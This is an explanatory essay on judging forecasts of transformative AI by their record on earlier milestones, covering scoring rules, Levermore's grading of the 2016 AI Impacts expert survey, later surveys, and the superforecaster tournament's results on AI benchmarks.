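# Judging forecasts of transformative AI by their record on earlier AI milestones

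## Why forecasts of transformative AI cannot yet be graded

A timeline forecast for transformative AI estimates when artificial intelligence will change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or will reach some related level, such as doing all human work. AI researchers, company founders, professional forecasters and hobbyists publish such estimates, with dates ranging from next year to the next century. Anyone who plans around these estimates has to decide which forecasters to believe. For weather or elections, they could look up each forecaster's record, but forecasts of transformative AI cannot yet be checked against the outcome. They can still check whether the same people correctly forecast smaller AI advances, whether their answers to related questions are consistent, and how their dates have moved as AI improved. How far to rely on this evidence depends on why the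 forecasts cannot be checked directly, and the first reason concerns the event being forecast.

### What is supposed to happen

Holden Karnofsky defined the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Roughly, it means AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition specifies the AI's consequences but not its abilities, so it is more inclusive than "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. People also use the word "transformative" for much smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes several levels of transformation, and judges that AI's effects on businesses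 and state surveillance at the time fell far short of an industrial revolution. A transition of that size also has no obvious date. The industrial revolution took decades, and a referee might rule on transformative AI only years after a company had built the system responsible.

Surveys of AI researchers use a narrower event, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. Economic transformation could therefore come after HLMI first exists in a laboratory, or before it, through less complete AI.

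The same survey, which reached 2,778 researchers in late 2023, shows how much the wording of a question can move a forecast date. The combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents were asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answers reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat humans at every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Yet the two dates are 69 years apart, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think harder about the obstacles. Some respondents may also have read it as a question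 about adoption, despite the instructions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends merging the two sets of answers, with only moderate confidence that this is an improvement.

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is the most popular name for the final event, but also the one with the least settled definition. Open Philanthropy's *glossary of terms* defines it as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. According to 吴's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), OpenAI's 2018 charter requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work. Google DeepMind grades AGI in five levels. The lack of an agreed definition became a practical problem in September 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen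 Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Even on a single benchmark, Astra's score depended on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

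Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the date earlier still. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, thinks today's systems still do not qualify, because they need far too much data and computing power. A decade-old forecast of "AGI by 2026" therefore counts as right, wrong or several years too late, depending on who grades it.

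Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development often choose a milestone in AI research itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say a superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. They use "top-expert-dominating AI" for systems better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They forecast the two separately, so quoting either forecast as "the date for AGI" would misreport them. In November 2026 all of them thought the first would likely arrive during 2027, while their probabilities for the second arriving before 2028 ran from 35% to 65%.

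### What a timeline forecast looks like

The most common form of forecast is a single year, which is ambiguous. It may be the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, or the mode, the single most likely year. The two differ because arrival cannot come before today but could come very late, which makes the distribution lopsided. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented a scenario that many readers took for a prediction that AGI would come in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. The difference matters for grading because a median of 2027 puts half of the forecaster's probability on arrival by then, whereas a modal year can hold a modest share and still be more likely than any other year.

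A fuller forecast gives three points, often the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for those years and the other half for the probability of arrival within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long right tail, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The two ways of asking should have produced the same result, but for HLMI the group asked for years reached a 50% chance at 17 years out, and the group asked for probabilities reached it at 34. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight because nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate. According to AI Impacts, taking the median across respondents instead of the mean would change the combined curve a good deal, but using a more flexible curve than the gamma would hardly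 change it.

A full probability distribution is the most useful form of forecast for a grader, because it gives a probability for any date. A median of 2047 alone doesn't show how likely the forecaster thought HLMI was by 2027, whereas the survey's combined curve gave that a 10% chance.

### How forecasts earn a score

Scoring needs a probability and a resolution, the ruling on what happened under criteria fixed beforehand. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the two. With *p* for each stated probability and *o* for each outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it is

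Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

and lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and grows more negative without limit as a forecaster gives less chance to the truth. Both are *proper* scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe.

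Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance should happen. A baseline is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "continue the trend", that a forecaster should beat. Without a baseline, a good score may only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the example of an easy prediction that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years.

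Many arguments about AI timelines use the *time horizon*, a measure estimated by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The time horizon can be checked, but it is only loosely connected to the arrival of transformative AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond even to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

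### How much non-arrival reveals

Whatever the disputes about AGI, transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense has not happened. Forecasters have still been partly tested, because every year without it counts a little against those who thought its arrival likely.

Suppose that one forecaster gave transformative AI a 20% chance by the end of 2026 and another gave it 2%, and that the year ends without it. The first had put 80% on what happened and the second 98%. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the first is the better guide change by the ratio of those numbers:

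new odds = old odds × (0.80 / 0.98) ≈ old odds × 0.82

Someone who had trusted the two equally would now give the first forecaster about 45% and the second 55%, which barely favors the second. Arrival would have multiplied the odds in favor of the first forecaster by 0.20/0.02, or ten, raising the first forecaster's share from 50% to about 91%. The scores show the same imbalance.

| Outcome by end of 2026 | Brier score, 20% forecast | Brier score, 2% forecast | Log score, 20% forecast | Log score, 2% forecast |
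|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival | 0.04 | 0.0004 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Arrival | 0.64 | 0.96 | −1.61 | −3.91 |

If each forecaster kept giving the same chance of arrival every year, it would take twelve years without transformative AI for the odds in favor of the one who gave the higher chance to fall below one to ten. That would be too late to help anyone decide whom to trust in 2026.

A forecast of early arrival can already fail, and it fails faster the more confident it is. Suppose we consider two forecasters equally likely to be right, and one gives a 90% chance of arrival within a year while the other gives almost none. A year without arrival would multiply the odds in favor of the first by about 0.10, leaving a split of roughly 9% to 91%. Forecasts of late arrival cannot yet be confirmed in a similar way. Forecasters with medians of 2060 and 2100 might have given 2% and 1% for 2026.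 If that year passed without arrival, the odds between them would change by a factor of only 0.98/0.99, so we would learn almost nothing about which of them is right. Any ranking made before the event will therefore favor whoever gave the lowest near-term probability, and someone who had ruled the event out entirely would rank first.

Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, illustrates this point with a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes fifty years on average to happen, and until it does, forecasters who say 2% have a worse record than those who say roughly zero. How much the event corrects this depends on the scoring rule. If the catastrophe happens in the fiftieth year, the total squared errors are nearly equal, at 0.98 for a forecaster who always said 2% and 1.00 for one who always said zero. Under the log score,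 the forecaster who always said zero receives an infinite penalty. The log score seems the better guide for rare and momentous events, though it also cannot penalize a forecast of zero until the event happens.

The arrival of transformative AI would still be only one data point. Nobody can judge a forecaster's calibration from one event, because a 2% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Polling more people doesn't help much, because their forecasts all share one outcome. Some 1,714 researchers answered the HLMI question, but if HLMI comes in 2031, those who gave that year a high chance for bad reasons will score as well as those who did so for good reasons.

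The grade would also come too late for most of its uses, because people want to know whom to trust while they can still prepare. Sempere adds that late resolution undermines forecasters' incentives, since someone whom AI has made extremely rich has little use for a prize for having foreseen it. Many forecasts are also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume no major disruption to science, and Lifland and colleagues forecast 2027 assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments slow AI development, those forecasts become void and cannot be graded.

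### What expired predictions teach

People have been predicting human-level AI for about as long as computers have existed, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to form a small historical record. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed the best-known collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint if the source gave a range and the year by which it gave a 50% chance if it gave probabilities. The resulting years varied widely, often differing by fifty years. The dates of fifteen predictions had already passed without human-level AI.

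Until the event happens, every expired prediction has failed, whatever the skill of the people who made it, and predictions with the earliest dates expire first. Those fifteen therefore don't prove that people always predict AI too soon. The sample also leans toward people who chose to speak in public. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that the handful of public predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic than later ones, but that a larger survey of the period was not. That survey is presumably Donald Michie's, from the 1970s, whose 67 AI and computing researchers AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* describes as not especially optimistic.

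Armstrong and Sotala used the collection to test two popular beliefs about AI predictions. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. The data did not support this. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of its end. The second is that people always predict AI about twenty years ahead, which is soon enough to matter but too late for them to be proved wrong during their careers. This had some support. A third of the predictions they classed as expert, 21 of 62, put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The failed predictions had much the same pattern.

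The most quoted conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts predict no differently from non-experts, is a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts. The column behind the finding recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument, so the same people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were counted in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the mix-up and attributed it to miscommunication over how the data were coded.

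Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 47% among futurists. The clustering remains after the correction in all three groups, though Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. The data are also somewhat sensitive to cleaning. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version, keeps only 65 of the 95 predictions. The median predicted year stays at 2030, but the mean moves from 2040 to 2046.

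The 2012 paper's argument about feedback is most of what still holds up. Experts do well when they repeat a task and quickly learn of their errors. Predicting when a machine that has never existed will arrive is a one-off task with no feedback, and many predictors in the paper's collection offered only their own impressions. This history supports wide uncertainty about any predicted date, but it gives no reason to move every date later. Since the machine has not arrived, every prediction that has come due has failed, and that would be true whether AI was five years away or a century away.

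Muehlhauser looked at forecasts on other subjects made ten or more years ahead, and found several reasons why their track record does little to fill this gap. Many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, and whether it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, for which the available sources disagreed. Forecasters seldom attached probabilities, so if half of someone's forecasts came true, we can't tell whether they had been 50% sure or 90% sure of them. There was usually no baseline to show how hard the questions were. Often there was also no plan to check the answers, so forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Few of the studies could isolate why one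 method had done better than another. Even a clear result on a subject such as defense spending might not apply to a grantmaker's decisions.

Current AI timelines avoid some of these problems. The better ones state probabilities and define the event carefully, and a few forecasters publish full probability distributions. The lack of a baseline is harder to fix, because an event that has never happened has no past frequency to compare with. Muehlhauser's ideal remedy is a set of well-designed experiments on many long-range questions, but each result would take at least ten years. If the shorter timelines are roughly right, transformative AI will arrive before those results do.

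Until forecasts of transformative AI can be graded, forecasters can be judged in three other ways. The first, which Armstrong and Sotala recommended, is to score the partial predictions that people make along the way. These concern milestones, which are earlier AI advances with a clear resolution, such as a benchmark score or a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they resolve often enough to build a record. The second is to check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another, which anyone can do without waiting for an outcome. For example, the combined answers put "every task" and "every occupation" 69 years apart, which is inconsistent if the two phrases mean the same thing. The third is to look at how a forecaster's dates change as evidence comes in, since a forecaster who can already tell which way the next change will go should have made it.

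## How milestone forecasts are scored

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about milestones as well as HLMI since 2016. The 352 respondents to its first survey gave dates for 32 narrow tasks, including folding laundry, winning at poker and writing simple Python code. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Patrick Levermore (2023) compared those dates with what AI could do by February 2023. He gave the experts a Brier score of 0.19 and concluded that they had done a fairly good job. Two days later he changed two of his rulings, which raised the score to 0.21.

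To reach either figure, Levermore had to decide what counted as success, turn each set of dates into a probability, and choose something to compare the result with. Several of these decisions change the score by more than the margin by which the experts beat a very simple rule. He also scored the median answer to each question, so his result measures the researchers as a group, and we can't use it to judge which of them to trust.

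### Choosing milestones and ruling on them

A scorer needs a list of milestones fixed before the outcomes were known, and has to score every item on it. Otherwise memorable cases, which are usually surprises, will dominate the score. The list should also mix easy tasks with hard ones, because anyone who doubts AI would score well for years on a list of very hard tasks. The 2016 list meets both requirements. The experts' median forecast was three years for winning the World Series of Poker and fifty years for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal.

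The resolution criteria are weaker. The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a top lab with ample resources could have it working within a year of deciding to try. Nobody can observe what a lab could have done, so Levermore asked whether anyone had publicly done the task within a year of the forecast date. Since he was writing 6.5 years after the survey, he scored the probabilities experts had given for 5.5 years.

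Levermore's substitute undercounts successes, because labs may not bother with a task or may not disclose that they have done it. The video game Angry Birds is the clearest case. Scott Alexander, who graded the same survey separately in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found only one task on which events had fallen outside the experts' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by then, and it had not, most likely because no leading lab was seriously trying. Levermore judged that ten tasks had been achieved, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, and called this number conservative.

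Other rulings depend on how one reads the question. The Python task was to build a system that could write code for an algorithm such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. Language models could write such code by 2021, but they had trained on public code that includes quicksort, so a researcher at AI Impacts objected that they had been given far more than the question allowed. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives when someone sets it the task, and he counted the task as achieved. A related task was to learn to sort lists much longer than any in the training data. The same researcher first rejected this one because language models did not meet the criteria. Levermore cited a different kind of program, a learned sorting method that beat standard routines on lists of up to a billion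 numbers, and the researcher eventually deferred to him.

A third dispute was over whether AI could write a history essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Alexander counted this milestone as achieved in 2023, but Levermore did not. A reader commenting on Levermore's post cited a philosophy professor who had called an essay written with ChatGPT the best in the class. Levermore thought the student had probably done some of the work. One commenter then had ChatGPT write an essay on whaling and the industrial revolution and asked a friend who teaches history to mark it. The friend gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not quite a high mark.

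### Turning three dates into one probability

For the essay task, the experts' median answers were a 10% chance within 2 years, 50% within 7 and 90% within 15. Nobody had asked them about 5.5 years, so the scorer has to fill the gap. Levermore rounded down to the last point that had been passed, which makes the forecast 10%. He also treated anything below 10% as 10%. Drawing a straight line between the two nearest points gives a very different number:

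10% + 40% × (5.5 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 38%

Levermore ruled that AI had not achieved the task, so the squared error is 0.01 with rounding and 0.14 with the straight line. If AI had achieved it, the errors would be 0.81 and 0.38.

Levermore warned that rounding makes the experts look too cautious and penalizes them unfairly, but across all 32 tasks the effect on their score nearly cancels out. Using the table in Levermore's revised post, straight lines give a Brier score of 0.216 and rounding gives 0.2125. The choice matters more for the number of achievements the experts expected. Their rounded probabilities add up to 6.8 tasks, which would suggest that they underestimated the pace of AI. With straight lines the total is 9.2, close to Levermore's estimate of about 9 and to the ten tasks he judged achieved.

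The survey's usual method is to fit a gamma curve to each respondent's answers, but a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so in general it cannot pass through three points. In an example from AI Impacts, a respondent put a 90% chance on an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such errors nearly cancel out in an average over hundreds of people, but they could badly distort a single forecaster's score. If the event had still not happened after 150 years, the respondent's own answer would get a log score of −2.3 and the fitted curve −8.5. For scoring individuals, it is better to use a curve that passes through all the points the respondent gave.

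### The score and what it depends on

With Levermore's rounding and his revised rulings, the calculation is short enough to set out in full.

| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Achieved | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.2125. The 50% row looks well calibrated, but with seven tasks it would look poorly calibrated only if nearly all or nearly none had happened. A quarter of the tasks in the 10% row happened. Part of that excess comes from rounding, since most of those forecasts were somewhat above 10% before they were rounded.

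The table also shows that the ruling on a task forecast at 50% doesn't affect the score, because the task adds 0.25 to the total either way. For a task at 10%, changing the ruling from "not achieved" to "achieved" raises the error from 0.01 to 0.81 and the final score by 0.025. Levermore changed two rulings. Beating the best players at StarCraft, a strategy game, went from achieved to not achieved, but the forecast was 50%, so the score didn't change. Explaining an AI's moves in a computer game went from not achieved to achieved. The forecast for that task was 10%, and this ruling accounts for the whole change in the final score from 0.19 to 0.21.

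The argument over sorting therefore doesn't affect the score, but ruling the Python task not achieved would bring it back down to 0.19, so a stricter judge would make the experts look better. Two more tasks at 10% are open to doubt: transcribing speech as well as a typical human, and reconstructing a scene from video. Levermore counted both as achieved, while Alexander counted them as achieved in one of his tables but not in another. If these two tasks and the Python task were all ruled not achieved, the experts would score 0.14. If all three counted as achieved and the essay did too, the score would be 0.24.

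The scoring date has a similar effect. If Levermore had used the probabilities for 6.5 years instead of 5.5, the score would have been 0.23, mainly because the Angry Birds forecast would have risen from 50% to 90%.

### Finding a baseline that is hard to beat

Levermore compared the experts with someone who says 50% to everything, who would score 0.25, and with someone who picks probabilities at random, who would score 0.33 on average. Both are easy to beat. A more demanding baseline gives every task the same probability, equal to the share of tasks that were achieved. This was 10/32, or about 31%, and the resulting score is

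(10/32) × (22/32) ≈ 0.215

The experts' score of 0.2125 is barely better than the baseline's 0.2148. Forecasters often express such comparisons as a skill score, which is the proportion of the baseline's error that a forecast removes. The experts' skill score is 1 − 0.2125/0.2148, or about 1%. It was 13% before Levermore changed his ruling on explaining moves.

Nobody knew that rate in 2016, but the experts' own forecasts implied a total of about nine tasks by 2023. Giving every task a probability of 9/32 yields a score of 0.216, about as good as the score for their 32 separate forecasts. The experts were close on the total, and their views on which tasks would come first made almost no difference to the score.

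The experts probably did know something about the order in which AI would master the tasks. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, so that laundry might receive the dates for poker, the score worsened to 0.31. He tried only one shuffle, though, and the average over all possible shuffles of his table is about 0.27. Roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts. The experts' knowledge improved their score only a little because they also drew large distinctions that turned out wrong. For instance, they gave Angry Birds and laundry much better chances than answering open-ended questions. Levermore thought that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the experts expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

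### Testing for bias toward early or late dates

A group of forecasters may have the order of events right but expect everything too soon or too late. To look for such a bias, a scorer can multiply or divide all the predicted waiting times by the same factor and score the forecasts again. If longer waiting times score better, for example, the forecasters expected the events too soon.

Levermore tried shifting the forecast dates by a factor of 1.5 in each direction, and both shifts made the score worse. His first post gave 0.26 and 0.27 for the two shifts, but its summary and main text assign these figures to opposite shifts. Recalculating from his revised table by his stated rule still shows both shifts worsening the score, but by less than he reported.

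| Version | Dates 1.5 times later | Dates as given | Dates 1.5 times sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore, first post | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.27 or 0.26 |
| Levermore, revised post | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Recalculated with rounding | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Recalculated with straight lines | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Levermore took this as a slight reason to distrust estimates more than 1.5 times earlier or later than the experts' own. The evidence is slight because, with rounding, making all the dates later changes only eight of the 32 probabilities, and making them earlier changes only six. The other forecasts stay at 10% either way, including nearly all those for the tasks that experts thought hardest. A test that rests on so few near-term tasks can rule out a large bias in forecasts for the first few years, but it can't show whether the same people's forecasts of events decades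 away were too early or too late.

### How much independent evidence 32 tasks provide

Chance affects all these comparisons. Even if the 32 outcomes had been independent, luck would typically move the gap between the experts and the constant forecast by roughly 0.035 (its standard error), about fifteen times the gap itself.

The outcomes were not independent either. A single advance can complete several tasks, and a forecaster who fails to foresee it will be wrong about all of them. According to Alexander, who used a panel of three judges, ChatGPT completed five tasks on the list when it came out in late 2022: answering factual questions, answering open-ended ones, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining game moves, and sorting long lists. Levermore counted all five as achieved, though he credited the sorting to another system. If ChatGPT had completed the other four just after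 his scoring date, the experts' score would have been 0.14 instead of 0.21. The release date of one product could therefore change the experts' score by far more than their margin over the constant forecast.

Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size. Suppose that the errors on *n* questions all have the same variance σ² and that every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then

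(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent questions it would be σ²/n. The correlated questions therefore carry as much information about the average as this number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about two, independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is two when the correlation r is 0.5. Thirty-two questions would also be equivalent to about two at a correlation of 0.5, and to about eight at 0.1. The true correlation among the survey's tasks is unknown, and it certainly varies between pairs, since a better language model does little to help with laundry. But even a modest correlation leaves far fewer than 32 independent tests.

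Dependence between forecast errors is worst for conclusions about the overall pace of AI, because a general speedup shifts every error in the same direction. It matters less for conclusions about the order of tasks, since a speedup that affects all tasks equally doesn't change their order. A scorer can reduce the dependence by choosing tasks from separate fields and spreading the scoring dates over several years, so that one product launch can't determine the outcome of most of the forecasts.

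### The later surveys

The 2022 survey asked a new and larger group of researchers about the same 32 tasks. Alexander admires the 2016 survey but judges this one harshly. By 2023 his judges counted nine tasks as achieved, all earlier than the experts' median forecast. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so early.

The count of nine early and none late makes the forecasts look worse than they were. The earliest median in the 2022 survey was 2024, so when Alexander graded it in 2023, tasks could only count as early, not late. Three of the nine had also happened before the survey began. One was poker, where the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. AI Impacts kept the question so that the list would match the earlier one, and the experts' median was 2027. Some respondents may have assumed that any task on the list must still be unsolved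 and wondered what they had misunderstood.

That excuse does not apply to the five tasks that ChatGPT completed about three months after the survey closed, for which the experts' median forecasts ranged from about four to ten years. The experts again expected Angry Birds to be solved soonest, and Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected tasks to be solved and the order in which AI solved them.

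This weakens the case for the 2016 experts considerably. The 2022 group came from the same conferences and, six years later, still gave many of the tasks about as many years as the 2016 group had. Forecasts made this way can match the actual dates if the survey happens to take place at the right time. But the argument about correlated errors applies here too. Five of the 2022 group's misses had a single cause, and three more were mistakes about the past, so Alexander's nine failures are much weaker evidence against the experts' foresight than nine independent failures would be.

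A better test of the 2016 survey became possible in 2026. Fifteen of its 32 tasks had a median of exactly ten years, and Levermore had counted six of those as achieved by early 2023. The survey also asked other respondents directly for the chance of each task being achieved within ten years, so their answers can be scored without rounding or curve fitting. The two sets of answers will score differently because the wording of the question changed the forecasts. Respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song said ten years, while those asked for the chance within ten years said only 27.5%.

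The 2023 survey will take longer to judge. Grace and colleagues expanded the list to 39 tasks and obtained around 250 estimates per task. The combined forecast gave all but six tasks at least a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years, so most of the median dates will have passed by 2033. One of the new tasks seemed likely to remain open for much longer.

### A famous problem solved 28 years early

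That task was solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which the survey labels "Millennium Prize". In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. AI Impacts asked researchers about the task again in its 2024 survey, which it says had 1,580 participants. Their median date was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution, with a computer-checked proof, to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

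Todd describes the task as solving an unsolved problem *like* a Millennium problem, which would let other famous problems count too. The Navier–Stokes result qualifies even if only Millennium problems count. If the survey's definition of "feasible" applies literally, the task became feasible even earlier than September 2026, because a lab that completes it in a given month could presumably have been less than a year from completing it for most of the preceding year. The researchers answered in December 2024, so on that definition, an event they placed thirty years away became feasible within about a year.

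Other forecasters were asked about nearly the same event, but under criteria that could produce different resolution dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert on a panel of 339 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially assist in solving one by 2040. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, is stricter. It requires an AI operating independently and a proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. The criteria can't explain the gap between 2035 and 2054, since the group with the stricter test gave the earlier date, but some of the gap may reflect who was answering. The same proof can settle the panel's question in 2026 and leave the Metaculus question open until a journal publishes it.

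A median of 2054 isn't enough to score the surveyed researchers, because it doesn't show what chance they gave to 2026. Todd's own forecast can be scored because he put the chance of the event by December 2027 at 7%, which he now calls "woefully off". His squared error is (0.07 − 1)², or 0.86, and his log score is −2.66. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 and −0.69.

A bad score on one question is weak evidence, since about one in fourteen events that deserve a 7% chance will happen. It would also be a mistake to judge the whole 2024 survey by its worst miss. But this result was not isolated. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds more important open problems, so the theorem-proving task from the 2016 survey appears to have been achieved as well. The experts had given that task a 10% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within fifty. These outcomes share a cause,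 so they count as roughly one large error about AI in mathematics.

That error may mean that the researchers underestimated the pace of AI in general, in which case their HLMI dates are probably too late as well, or only that they overestimated how hard mathematics is for machines. The 2016 answers suggest that they misjudged the difficulty of particular tasks at least in part. The same experts expected AI to fold laundry as well as humans within about 5.5 years, but Levermore judged that it still could not in early 2023. Making every date earlier would have improved their mathematics forecast but worsened their laundry forecast. HLMI requires machines to do both, so its date may depend most on the tasks that the researchers thought were easy.

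## How superforecasters and AI experts did on AI milestones

The AI Impacts surveys show how AI researchers did as a group, but not whether people with a proven forecasting record would have done better. Two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, put the same questions to specialists and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, which were mostly about short-range geopolitical questions. If forecasting skill carries over to AI, they should predict AI milestones at least as well as the specialists. In the first project, the superforecasters did worse, and both groups expected much less progress than occurred.

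### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, along with many shorter-term events that would show who was accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 of them were superforecasters and 89 were experts.

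Participants first made their forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organizers then put superforecasters and experts in separate groups, and later merged the groups so the two sides could argue before revising their forecasts. They promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Since nobody can grade the longest-range forecasts for decades, they also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and correctly predicted what other participants would forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds.

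The experts were not a typical sample of their professions. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the AI experts may have expected faster progress than most of their colleagues. The work was also slow. One participant remembered spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics, then waiting so long for comments that the details had faded.

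### Both groups underestimated AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four about what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| Milestone | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
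| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, the figure is presumably the chance the group gave AI of scoring at least as high as it did. Both averages are far below the 50% or so that well-calibrated forecasters should average over many questions, because results should land in the upper half of their forecasts as often as in the lower half.

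The Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so the result could so far only count as early, not late. The same was true of the tasks from the 2022 survey that Alexander graded in 2023. Leaving the question out raises the averages to 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, so the underestimate does not depend on it.

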